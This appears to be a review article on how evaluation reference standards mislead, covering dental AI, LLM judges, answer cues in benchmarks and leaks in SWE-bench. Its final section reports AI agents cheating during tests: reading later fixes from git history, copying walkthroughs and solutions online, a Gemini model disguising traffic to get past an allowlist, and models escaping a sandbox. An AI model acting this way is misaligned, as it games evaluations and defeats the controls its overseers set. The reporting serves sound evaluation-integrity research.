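When the label is a reader's interpretation of the same image the model sees, the reported sensitivity is the probability that the model agrees with a reader who saw a lesion. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what such a sensitivity would imply about the disease itself if the model only reproduced the reader's labels.

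Suppose 1,000 teeth are diseased and readers detect 27% of them. Then 270 carry the label "diseased" and 730 carry the label "healthy". A model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% against those labels. If it flags the 270 at its usual rate for teeth labelled diseased, it finds 243. If it flags the 730 at its usual rate for teeth labelled healthy, which is 2%, it finds about 15 more. That makes 258 of 1,000, so a reported sensitivity of 0.90 corresponds to a true one of about 0.26. In general:

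Se_true = Se_AI × Se_H + (1 − Sp_AI)(1 − Se_H)

Se_AI and Sp_AI are the model's sensitivity and specificity against the reader's labels, and Se_H is the reader's sensitivity to the disease. The first term covers the lesions the reader saw, and the second covers those the reader missed.

The diseased teeth can always be split into those the reader caught and those the reader missed. The calculation then assumes that, once the reader's label is fixed, the presence of disease makes no further difference to the model's output. This means that among diseased teeth the reader caught, the model has to be positive as often as it is among all teeth the reader labelled diseased. Among diseased teeth the reader missed, it has to be positive only as often as it is among all teeth the reader labelled healthy.

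A real model can depart from the second assumption in either direction. If it flags none of the lesions that the readers missed, its true sensitivity falls slightly, from 26% to 24%. Its true sensitivity could also be much higher than the formula implies. Suppose the 1,000 diseased teeth are among 20,000 teeth, and the readers never call a healthy tooth diseased. They then call 19,730 teeth healthy, and a model with 98% specificity flags about 395 of those. If all 395 were lesions that the readers had missed, the model would find 638 of the 1,000, or 64%. The same reported figures are therefore compatible with a true sensitivity of 24% or 64%, and researchers can't tell these cases apart if the readers are their only reference.

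The inputs are uncertain too. The 27% comes from cadavers, and the 98% is a pooled estimate with a confidence interval of 87% to 100%. With 87% in place of 98%, the formula gives 34%. For these reasons, Alkhattab and Bokhary call the result a scenario and warn against using it to correct published figures. Even the direction can change if the reader's errors are unrelated to the model's.

The 339 teeth provide one test of the formula. Diagnocat's sensitivity and specificity against the specialists were 67.9% and 95.7%, and the specialists' own sensitivity against the 3D scans was 65.3%. From these figures, the formula predicts that Diagnocat's sensitivity against the scans would be 45.8%, close to the measured 47.9%. On these teeth, the product behaved much like an imitation of a human reader. This comparison was possible only because the patients had 3D scans, which a same-image study lacks.

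### Why blinding the labeller doesn't help

Hiding the model's output from the labeller prevents only strict incorporation bias, in which that output enters the label. Alkhattab and Bokhary found nothing in any of the methods sections to suggest that this had happened, so hiding the output would not have helped. The labeller and the model miss the same lesions because neither can detect a lesion that the X-ray doesn't show.

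In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions*, Albochi, Kamel and colleagues (2026) had different people handle the X-rays, the 3D scans and the AI results, each blind to the others' findings. But they gave Diagnocat the 3D scans, and the reference was a reading of those same scans. Despite the blinding, Diagnocat's sensitivity of 84.2% (85 of 101 lesions) therefore partly measures how well two readings of the same scans agree. In the study by Allihaibi and colleagues, a reading of a 3D scan was an independent reference because the product was given only the flat X-ray.

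The 84.2% is still less doubtful than a figure based on flat X-rays, because a 3D scan misses far fewer lesions and so leaves less room for the model and the answer key to share errors. The pooled results for AI on 3D scans need the same caution. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation* gives a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because many studies describe their reference standards incompletely.

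For a flat X-ray, an independent reference can be a 3D scan, a tissue sample or the patient's later course. When researchers can't scan everyone, Alkhattab and Bokhary suggest scanning some of the patients and correcting the results statistically, or reporting how the results would change under plausible rates of shared error.

### Answer keys written by a language model

A language model that writes the answer key for a test is much like the dentist who reads the X-ray. It works from the same question as the model being tested, and the two models often share much of their training text.

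*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with known solutions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

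Kim and colleagues then replaced the true answer key with one model's answers and scored the other models against them. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the answers, especially models related to it, and lowered the scores of more accurate models.

A constructed example shows how errors in a model-written key distort scores. Suppose the model that writes the key gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 4 of the 20 that the key has wrong, so it loses 4 points. Both models are wrong on the other 16, and if they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the weaker model gains about 10 points and scores about 66. A stronger model gets 90 right, including 12 of the 20 that the key has wrong. It loses 12 points, gains about 5, and scores about 83. The gap between the weaker and stronger models shrinks from 30 points to about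 17, and a perfect model would score only 80.

Evaluators also use models to filter questions, for instance by dropping those where a strong model disagrees with the proposed answer. This removes some faulty answers, but it also drops questions where the proposed answer is right and the model is wrong, and it keeps faulty answers that the model shares. The remaining test therefore favours models that resemble the filter. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBench-Pro, a test for AI graders, and added a manual review after a check by language models. Such a review can catch faulty answers among the remaining questions, but it can't restore questions that a filter has dropped.

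### Judges related to the model they grade

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving health advice, have no single correct answer, so evaluators often ask a language model, called a judge, to pick the better of two responses or to check a response against a list of criteria. The judge's judgments serve as the reference standard, and they can favour a model that learned from the judge or from a related model.

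In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then training separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models, or "teachers", then judged these "students" against each other on two public benchmarks. The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared, as a percentage of that average.

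For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the average win rate were 50%, that would mean about 62% from the student's own teacher and 38% from the other. Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
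| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama for both types of student. It was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model.

The leakage score compares judges only with each other, so it can't show which of them is right. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the judges' choices with human preferences. GPT-4 often chose the response from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs when people preferred the other response. It made this mistake 17.8 percentage points more often than the reverse one.

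Hiding the author's identity wouldn't help here either, because the judges were already no better than chance, and sometimes worse, at recognising their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right in 82.4% of cases, so the answers did carry traces of their origin. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

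In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) later studied four open model families without any deliberate training. They collected 9,312 judgments, with every family judging responses from all four. They found that whether a judge favours its own family over others mostly reflects the quality of the responses. By that measure, Qwen looked biased by 16 points and Yi by none. They then compared different judges on the same responses. Gemma's responses, for example, received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the others. By this better measure, all four families favoured their own by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6.

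Clear criteria leave less room for taste, but a judge can still share mistakes with the model whose work it grades. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether programs would pass specific tests, which a computer can verify. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failing program of its own as one from an unrelated model. Because 97% of its verdicts were right overall, this ratio is based on a small number of errors. A likely explanation is that a model that misreads a problem while writing a program misreads it again while judging. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports this explanation. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly on tasks that the judge itself did poorly, while much of the remaining self-preference was for responses that really were better.

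Pombal and colleagues also studied HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, where self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Because no computer can verify the benchmark's criteria, they used the majority vote of five models as the reference, and those five included some of the judges they were assessing. This is strict incorporation bias, since a judge's own verdict helped decide whether that verdict was correct. Pombal and colleagues note that their reference makes self-preference look smaller than it is.

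Other results are less alarming. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it judges hard questions badly. When they compared these choices with the judge's votes on another model's answers, only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the total effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong sign that its judges favoured models from their own families, and its comparisons between models were stable across judges. A score from a related judge should be checked, and the size of the effect has to be measured for each benchmark.

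### How much a panel of judges adds

The usual precaution is to use a judge from an unrelated model family, or several judges. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family for evaluation, but warns that bias may persist because different families are trained on overlapping text.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent information a panel of judges provides. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Their ten open judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4.

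Those three judges were also the most accurate group in the study, and their majority vote matched the reference on 93.3% of 400 pairs of responses. Adding weaker open judges to a panel of six leading models doubled the panel's independent information, but the mixed panel matched the reference on only 91.5%. The danger in shared errors is overconfidence. In one set of comparisons, treating every vote as separate evidence produced a statistically significant difference in 28% of samples where a test that counted each pair once did not.

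Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Judges that often agree can therefore still share many mistakes.

Developers can at least avoid using the same judge for training and testing. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes systems that learned from one judge and were evaluated by another. Under the second judge, a smaller system scored 0.771 on a measure of ranking quality, while the larger system that had taught it scored 0.577. The paper's proposed explanation is that the larger system had learned the first judge's quirks. The judges were kept separate only during the experiment, and both may have learned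 from the same text long before.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against true answers. In practice, people must grade a sample of responses from every model in the comparison, because a judge's average accuracy can hide an error that benefits only one model.

### When agreement is the aim

It is legitimate to use labels from the same source when the stated goal is to reproduce them. A dental clinic may want software that marks the dark patches an experienced reader would mark, to save time or draw attention to them. As Alkhattab and Bokhary acknowledge, an expert's reading of the same X-ray is then the right reference, provided the developers report the result as agreement with readers.

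When the developers say that the software detects apical periodontitis, they are making a different claim, because a model could agree perfectly with the people who read the X-rays about the dark patches and still be wrong about the disease. X-rays miss some lesions, and some dark patches have other causes. In one series of 1,611 lesions, 5.6% didn't originate from inside the tooth, and in a series of surgical biopsies the share was 42.4%.

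The same distinction applies to language models. If a company wants to know which of two replies its users will like, the users' preferences are the correct reference, and a judge that predicts them well is accurate by definition. But those preferences can't show whether the medical advice in a reply is correct.

Even a score presented only as agreement with a human reader needs a human baseline. A model that matches a reader on 80% of teeth is doing well if two specialists agree with each other on 78%, and poorly if they agree on 95%. Only 17 of the 44 dental studies reported a statistic for agreement among their labelers.

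## How can a question give away its own answer?

A test with an accurate and independent answer key is still flawed if its questions point to the answers. People who write test questions have habits, such as making the correct option longer than the wrong ones or putting a "not" into false statements, and a model can learn to exploit these habits. Someone who checks the questions one by one may miss a pattern that shows up only across thousands of them.

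Researchers look for such cues with a partial-input baseline. They remove something a test-taker should need, such as the question above a list of options, and compare a model's score on what is left with the score expected from guessing. If the model does much better than guessing, it must have found the answer some other way.

### Guessing the label without the premise

The method became well known through tests of natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, the premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

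In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. The classifier looks only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Without the premises, it should have done no better on new hypotheses than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time, but it was right 67.0% of the time.

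In one set of items, the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker's true hypothesis says that there are "at least three people" there, the one that could be true or false says that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one says that she is not taking money for them. Across the dataset, vague numbers tend to indicate entailment, stated purposes tend to indicate a neutral label, and negations tend to indicate contradiction. The sample item in the workers' instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns, since its true hypothesis mentioned "animals outdoors" and both words became typical of entailment.

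In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, a model that saw no premises scored higher than always giving the most common label would. The comparison matters because a high score alone doesn't show that the hypotheses give away the answers. On one dataset, the model without premises scored 85.3%, the same as always giving the most common label.

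Deleting the items that a classifier can guess doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers remove every contradiction containing the word "no", the word remains in the other two categories and becomes a cue for them.

### Choosing from the options alone

Modern language models don't need special training to answer incomplete questions. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science where most questions have four options and guessing gives about 25%.

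Some of this success comes from superficial cues in the answer options. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine without seeing the question, because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

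In other cases the model infers the question from the options. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, the question is probably about recycling, and the soda can is the answer. When models tried this on ARC and answered correctly, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues argue that this is less of a flaw, since a model needs relevant knowledge to do it, but they can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

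A follow-up study, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), turns the distinction into a rule. It flags a question only if at least two of three models can answer it from the options alone and the guessed question differs from the real one. Of the 12 benchmarks tested, one had 21% of its questions flagged. A language model compares the guessed and real questions. It agreed with human reviewers in 82% of test cases, while never flagging anything would have agreed in 64%, so the 21% figure is a rough estimate.

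A more drastic check is to remove the options and have the model write its own answer. *DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, did this with AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and the average score of the fairly small models it tested fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Lucky guesses could account for about 15 of the 37 points lost, because a model that knows 40.53% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score about 55%. The other 22 or so could come from cues in the options, but also from the fact that recognising a right answer is easier than producing it.

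### Answering without the image

Tests with pictures have long had this problem. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that researchers rebalanced early datasets because so many of the questions could be answered from the text alone. One result was VQA-v2, from 2017, but *DatBench* reports that models can still answer over 70% of its questions without the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the pictures, and didn't mention that anything was missing. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. They often described in detail pictures they had never received.

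That percentage exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70% with the images could keep 71% of its score by tossing a coin. For two benchmarks with five options per question, the paper's counts allow a comparison that subtracts chance:

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share of score kept | Share kept after subtracting chance |
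|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

By this measure, between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the models' success above chance didn't require the images, which is still a lot for tests of visual understanding.

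Asadi and colleagues also repeated the old language-inference experiment on chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, the largest benchmark in that field, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it outperformed all the leading image models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The underlying model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have learned how the questions are written and which answers are common.

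Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *MMGist* why a model can answer a question about an image from the text alone. Either the wording leaves only one plausible answer, or the question asks for a fact the model already knows. Without the images, five models from different companies scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions. Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks because the models answered them correctly too often without the image.

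The check is still necessary for newer models and benchmarks. On the 960 questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), published in November, GPT-6 Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has far fewer questions that can be answered this way. GPT-6 Astra tried its 522 tasks three times each without the pictures or videos, and solved only 4 of them every time and 67 at least once. Many of the 67 were questions with two possible answers. Others contained a cue, such as a question about what natural process created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing". The model answered that it was a flash flood or mudflow, and invented visual evidence for this.

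Some developers now build such checks into their tests from the start. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, describes one run without the image and another without the question.

### How much is luck?

Chance becomes harder to calculate when researchers pool several models. *DatBench* notes that if *M* models each guess at random among *N* options, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*M*, which is 76% for five models and four options. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 46.1% of 4,751 image questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. The questions came in several formats, some open-ended, so the 76% doesn't apply directly. But the 46.1% clearly includes some lucky guesses, so it can't be read as the share of questions that contain a cue.

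The same issue affects the fix that Asadi and colleagues propose, which is to delete every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. If three models guessed at random among five options, 49% of the questions would be deleted. On MicroVQA, the procedure deleted 77%. All three models got the remaining questions wrong without the image, and some of those are simply questions they tend to get wrong. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them even with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models involved. That comparison is still useful, since the ranking changed on two of their three benchmarks.

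Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) account for chance more carefully in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*. They looked at MMStar, whose developers had already filtered out questions that models could solve without the image. On 303 of its 1,500 questions (20.2%), three models did exactly as well on average without the image as with it. When the researchers shuffled the image-free results among the questions to estimate how many ties would occur by chance, they got 17.0%, which leaves only 3.2 points to explain. A tie also often just means that a question is hard. All three models failed 164 of the tied questions both with and without the image, and all three answered only 26 correctly without it.

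A low score without the image isn't always reassuring either, because some models decline to answer. One of the three, GPT-5 nano, gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions when the image was missing, compared with 10.3% when it was there. The instructions can also lower the score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 generally did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they said nothing. Evaluators who only ask for guesses may therefore miss some of the cues.

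### Does the model use the cue when it has the whole question?

A partial-input baseline shows what the first section called exposure, meaning that the input contains a cue a model can exploit. The same model may still use the full question when given it, just as a student who can guess half the answers from the options alone might solve the problems properly when allowed to see them.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a language-inference model was ignoring the premise and relying on the hypothesis. The model scored 91% on SNLI when given both sentences, and a version trained on the hypotheses alone scored 70%. Srikanth and Rudinger picked items that a model could get right from superficial cues and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis and any cues in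 it the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false when the premise put the girl in a green field, so the new premise put her in the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label.

The model mostly didn't rely on the cue. For five of the six possible changes of label, it gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases, but for changes from neutral to entailment it did so in only 42%. A later study of more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models with the full input sometimes do rely on the cue, depending on the task and the data.

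Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models rely heavily on cues, because the best model they tested scored 93.4% on items that their classifier could guess without the premise and 72.7% on the rest. But this gap doesn't establish their conclusion, since items that are easy to guess may also be easier to solve properly.

To find out whether today's models use a cue, researchers have to change it while leaving everything else in view. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) does this by varying the length of the answer options. Models that could see the image and the question still tended to choose longer options, and making the correct one longer often raised accuracy by 40% to 70%. The effect was smaller but still present in more advanced models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

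Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, built language-inference items with several cues that all suggest entailment, although entailment is the correct answer for only a third of the items. With three such cues, GPT-5.1 got 70.7% right, Gemini 3 Flash 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 81.9%. With five cues, their scores fell to 55.8%, 54.7% and 61.1%, and letting the models reason before answering added only one to two points. Disputable labels may explain part of this drop. A third of the five-cue items are labelled neutral only because the hypothesis calls the person "he" and the premise never says that the person is a man. A reader who takes "he" to mean the person just mentioned would reasonably disagree with that label.

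Training contamination can also produce a high partial-input score. A model that has memorised a question may need only the options to recall the answer. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for benchmark questions and found 47% of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in exact or nearly exact form. Asadi and colleagues found that models given no images did significantly better when the prompt named the dataset, which suggests that they had seen some of it in training. Memorisation is unlikely when the model is older than the benchmark, as in the chest X-ray experiment.

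### Bug reports that contain the fix

Programming benchmarks can leak the answer more directly. SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, gives a model a real problem report from the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the software it concerns. The model must change the code so that it passes tests written for the developers' fix. The people who report bugs are often programmers, and some include the solution in their report. One report about SymPy, a mathematics program, contained the exact code change needed.

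Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined the problems that SWE-agent, a programming agent running GPT-4, had supposedly solved. The agent was at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard at the time, with a score of 12.47%. They excluded the doubtful solutions and arrived at 3.97%. Their counts show what the difference consists of:

| | Problems | Share of all 2,294 |
|---|---|---|
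| Recorded as solved | 286 | 12.47% |
| No log confirming that all tests passed | 35 | 1.53% |
| Fix stated in the report or comments | 82 | 3.57% |
| Faulty or misplaced change that passed weak tests | 78 | 3.40% |
| Left after filtering | 91 | 3.97% |

Leaked fixes therefore account for about 3.6 of the 8.5 points, and weak tests for nearly as much. (The paper also gives the filtered score as 5.49% in one place, which doesn't match these counts.) The 82 problems are 32.67% of the 251 solutions with complete logs. The share was almost the same, 37 of 112, in a smaller version of the benchmark that human reviewers had screened for unclear reports.

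The 3.97% is probably too low. Aleithan and colleagues didn't rerun the agent with the fixes deleted from the reports, so they can't tell how many of the 82 problems it would have solved anyway. But over 94% of the problems predate the models' training cutoffs, so some of the remaining 91 solutions could be memorised.

### State the behaviour, not the fix

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, adds a human-written specification to each problem. This should make tasks clearer, but it can also reveal too much. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them. For 22 of these (18 repaired and 4 removed), the main reason was that the instructions gave away details of the solution or the tests. Fixes that agents can find in a project's history or online are a separate problem.

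One of the 22 is about the encrypted email service Tutanota. The original instructions told the agent to update the error handling around the function `aes256Decrypt` inside `decrypt`, which revealed exactly where to make the change. The repaired version describes only what the program must do: when the encryption library raises an error, the application must convert it into its own `CryptoError`, and the part that manages login credentials must convert that into another named error. The agent now has to find the right place in the code on its own. The error names are still hints, but the tests may depend on them, and an agent could hardly guess them.

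Much more often, writers leave out too much. In 141 tasks, the main defect was that the tests checked something the instructions never mentioned. In one task, agents had to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions returned "Sample.app". No agent solved the task until the repairers added an instruction to drop the ".app" ending, after which all five agents they tried solved it.

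Dan and colleagues' engineers followed one rule for both problems. The instructions must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution achieves it. Some tests check how the original programmer happened to write the code, so a fair description would give the solution away. The engineers removed those tasks.

To check each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original instructions nor the solution wrote a program from the new instructions alone, and it had to pass the hidden tests. Passing shows that the instructions contain enough information, but it can't rule out a leak, since an engineer who was given the whole solution in the instructions would pass too. The project relied on judgement to identify leaks, and the engineers and reviewers sometimes disagreed. The engineers rejected 26 of the reviewers' claims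 that a task leaked its solution, more than for any other kind of defect.

Dan and colleagues don't report how much the 22 leaks raised any agent's score. The leaks affected 3% of the tasks, so they can't have added more than about 3 percentage points, and they probably added less, because a strong agent would have solved some of those tasks without the hints.

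## How do AI agents come across the answer during a test?

An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and chooses what to read next. Its input is therefore everything it can open before it submits its work, whereas a model in an ordinary question-and-answer test reads only what the evaluator gives it. Even if the evaluator removes every hint from the wording of a task, the agent may still find the complete answer in a nearby folder or on a public website.

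In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) identify five types of contamination, meaning ways that information about a test can improperly raise a score. In four of them the information reaches the model through its training data, and in the fifth the model acquires it during the test. They conclude that a benchmark's developers can't certify that it is free of the fifth type, because whether an agent gets the answer depends on the model, its tools and its network access in a particular run. Anyone who reports a score therefore has to check the runs that produced it.

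Evaluators often build tests from past events, which provide realistic tasks and a ready-made reference standard, but the answers may already be public. SWE-bench uses real reports of bugs that programmers fixed long ago. Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skills, uses puzzles from past competitions in which contestants had to find a secret string called a flag. Many contestants later published walkthroughs. Medical benchmarks reuse exam questions that study websites reprint with the answers.

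### Later versions in the project history

Programmers use a system called Git to record every change to a project, so that they can return to any earlier version. To set up a bug-fixing task, an evaluator returns the project to its state just before the fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, explains that the original software for running these tasks left the later history in place. An agent could then look up the fix without a network connection.

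In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened version of SWE-bench, discovered agents doing this. CAISI then searched its own logs for the same behavior. In some runs, Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes to the project, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. One of those changes altered tests related to the bug, which could still have helped the model.

Evaluators can keep agents from finding the answer in the later history by removing that history. CAIS moves the original history to a hidden folder while the agent works and gives it a new history with a single entry. The old history is still on the machine, so this works only if the agent doesn't find the folder. Dan and colleagues, who repaired SWE-Bench Pro, deleted the fixes from the history.

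### Fixes and walkthroughs on the web

CAISI also looked for answers that agents had found online. A language model searched the logs of past evaluations for cheating, and people checked every successful case that CAISI reported. On Cybench's 40 tasks, CAISI found four solutions that came from the web, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's earlier model o3. In one, GPT-5 opened a walkthrough and searched it for text formatted like a flag.

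On SWE-bench Verified, five models each tried 498 tasks once. The review found two tasks that o3 had solved after looking up a newer version of the code, and none for the other four models. CAISI had left the internet open so that agents could install the software packages they needed, and o3 used the same connection to read how someone else had fixed the bugs.

Two tasks out of 498 can't have raised o3's score by more than 0.4 percentage points. But CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, and a later search of Cybench logs found more. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues grouped similar logs before an AI agent examined them. They found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), across 13 tasks and four models, and describe this as about four times as common as earlier estimates. That matches the ratio of their 16 cases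 to CAISI's four, but CAISI doesn't report how many successful runs it searched, so the two rates can't be compared.

Copying from the web has been much more common in some later tests. Dan and colleagues disabled network access after a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they ran Claude Opus 5 on their 642 repaired tasks with the network open, 32 runs contacted code-hosting sites and 25 downloaded the project the task was about. A download doesn't prove that the model copied the fix or would have failed otherwise.

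Evaluators can close this channel by blocking particular addresses or by allowing only listed ones. CAIS blocks GitHub's addresses. That would stop an agent from fetching the fix there, but the agent could still get a newer version of the software through a package service, as o3 did in CAISI's tests. Dan and colleagues allow only the model's own address while the agent works. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a request to a package service as traffic to that address, and the system refused it.

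Listing the allowed addresses is safer than listing the blocked ones because the evaluator doesn't have to think of every site that might hold the answer. But it still depends on the agent staying inside its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment where it runs. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test broke out of their sandbox. According to Angulo and colleagues, the published accounts disagree on whether the models reached an answer key.

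### Pages that host the benchmark

An agent that searches the web for help with a question may find the question itself, along with its official answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI measured how often this happens by testing three search agents from the company Perplexity on three public benchmarks. They checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

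On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, this happened to each agent on about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In one case, an agent worked out an incorrect answer, found the official one in a copy of the dataset, and submitted that instead.

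Two agents were more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam questions when they had retrieved a copy of the exam, one by more than 10 points and the other by 20. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked the agents' access to Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%.

The drop of about 15% applies only to the questions for which an agent had found a copy. CAISI leaves this out when it cites the study, which makes the figure easy to misread. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents had found copies of about 84 of the 2,500 questions. If the 15% means percentage points, blocking the site changed the result on about 13 questions, or 0.5% of the test. Han and colleagues call the overall drop modest, but they point out that a single percentage point can change the ranking of leading models on this benchmark.

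The study counted a page as a leak only if its address was on Hugging Face and contained the benchmark's name, so it missed copies on other sites. When Han and colleagues restricted the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were also lower than with open search. This suggests that later pages had helped, although the date filter was imperfect. The 3% figure applies only to Perplexity's agents. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

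Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the text of the pages as well as their addresses. They distinguished search results that point to a site hosting benchmarks, pages that contain the question or its source without the answer, and pages that contain both question and answer. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that searches the web over many steps, on six medical benchmarks.

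The agent found both the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) from MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams. On the other five benchmarks, the rate ranged from 0.9% to 7.7%. MedMCQA is one of the older sets, and exam-preparation websites and forums have reprinted it widely.
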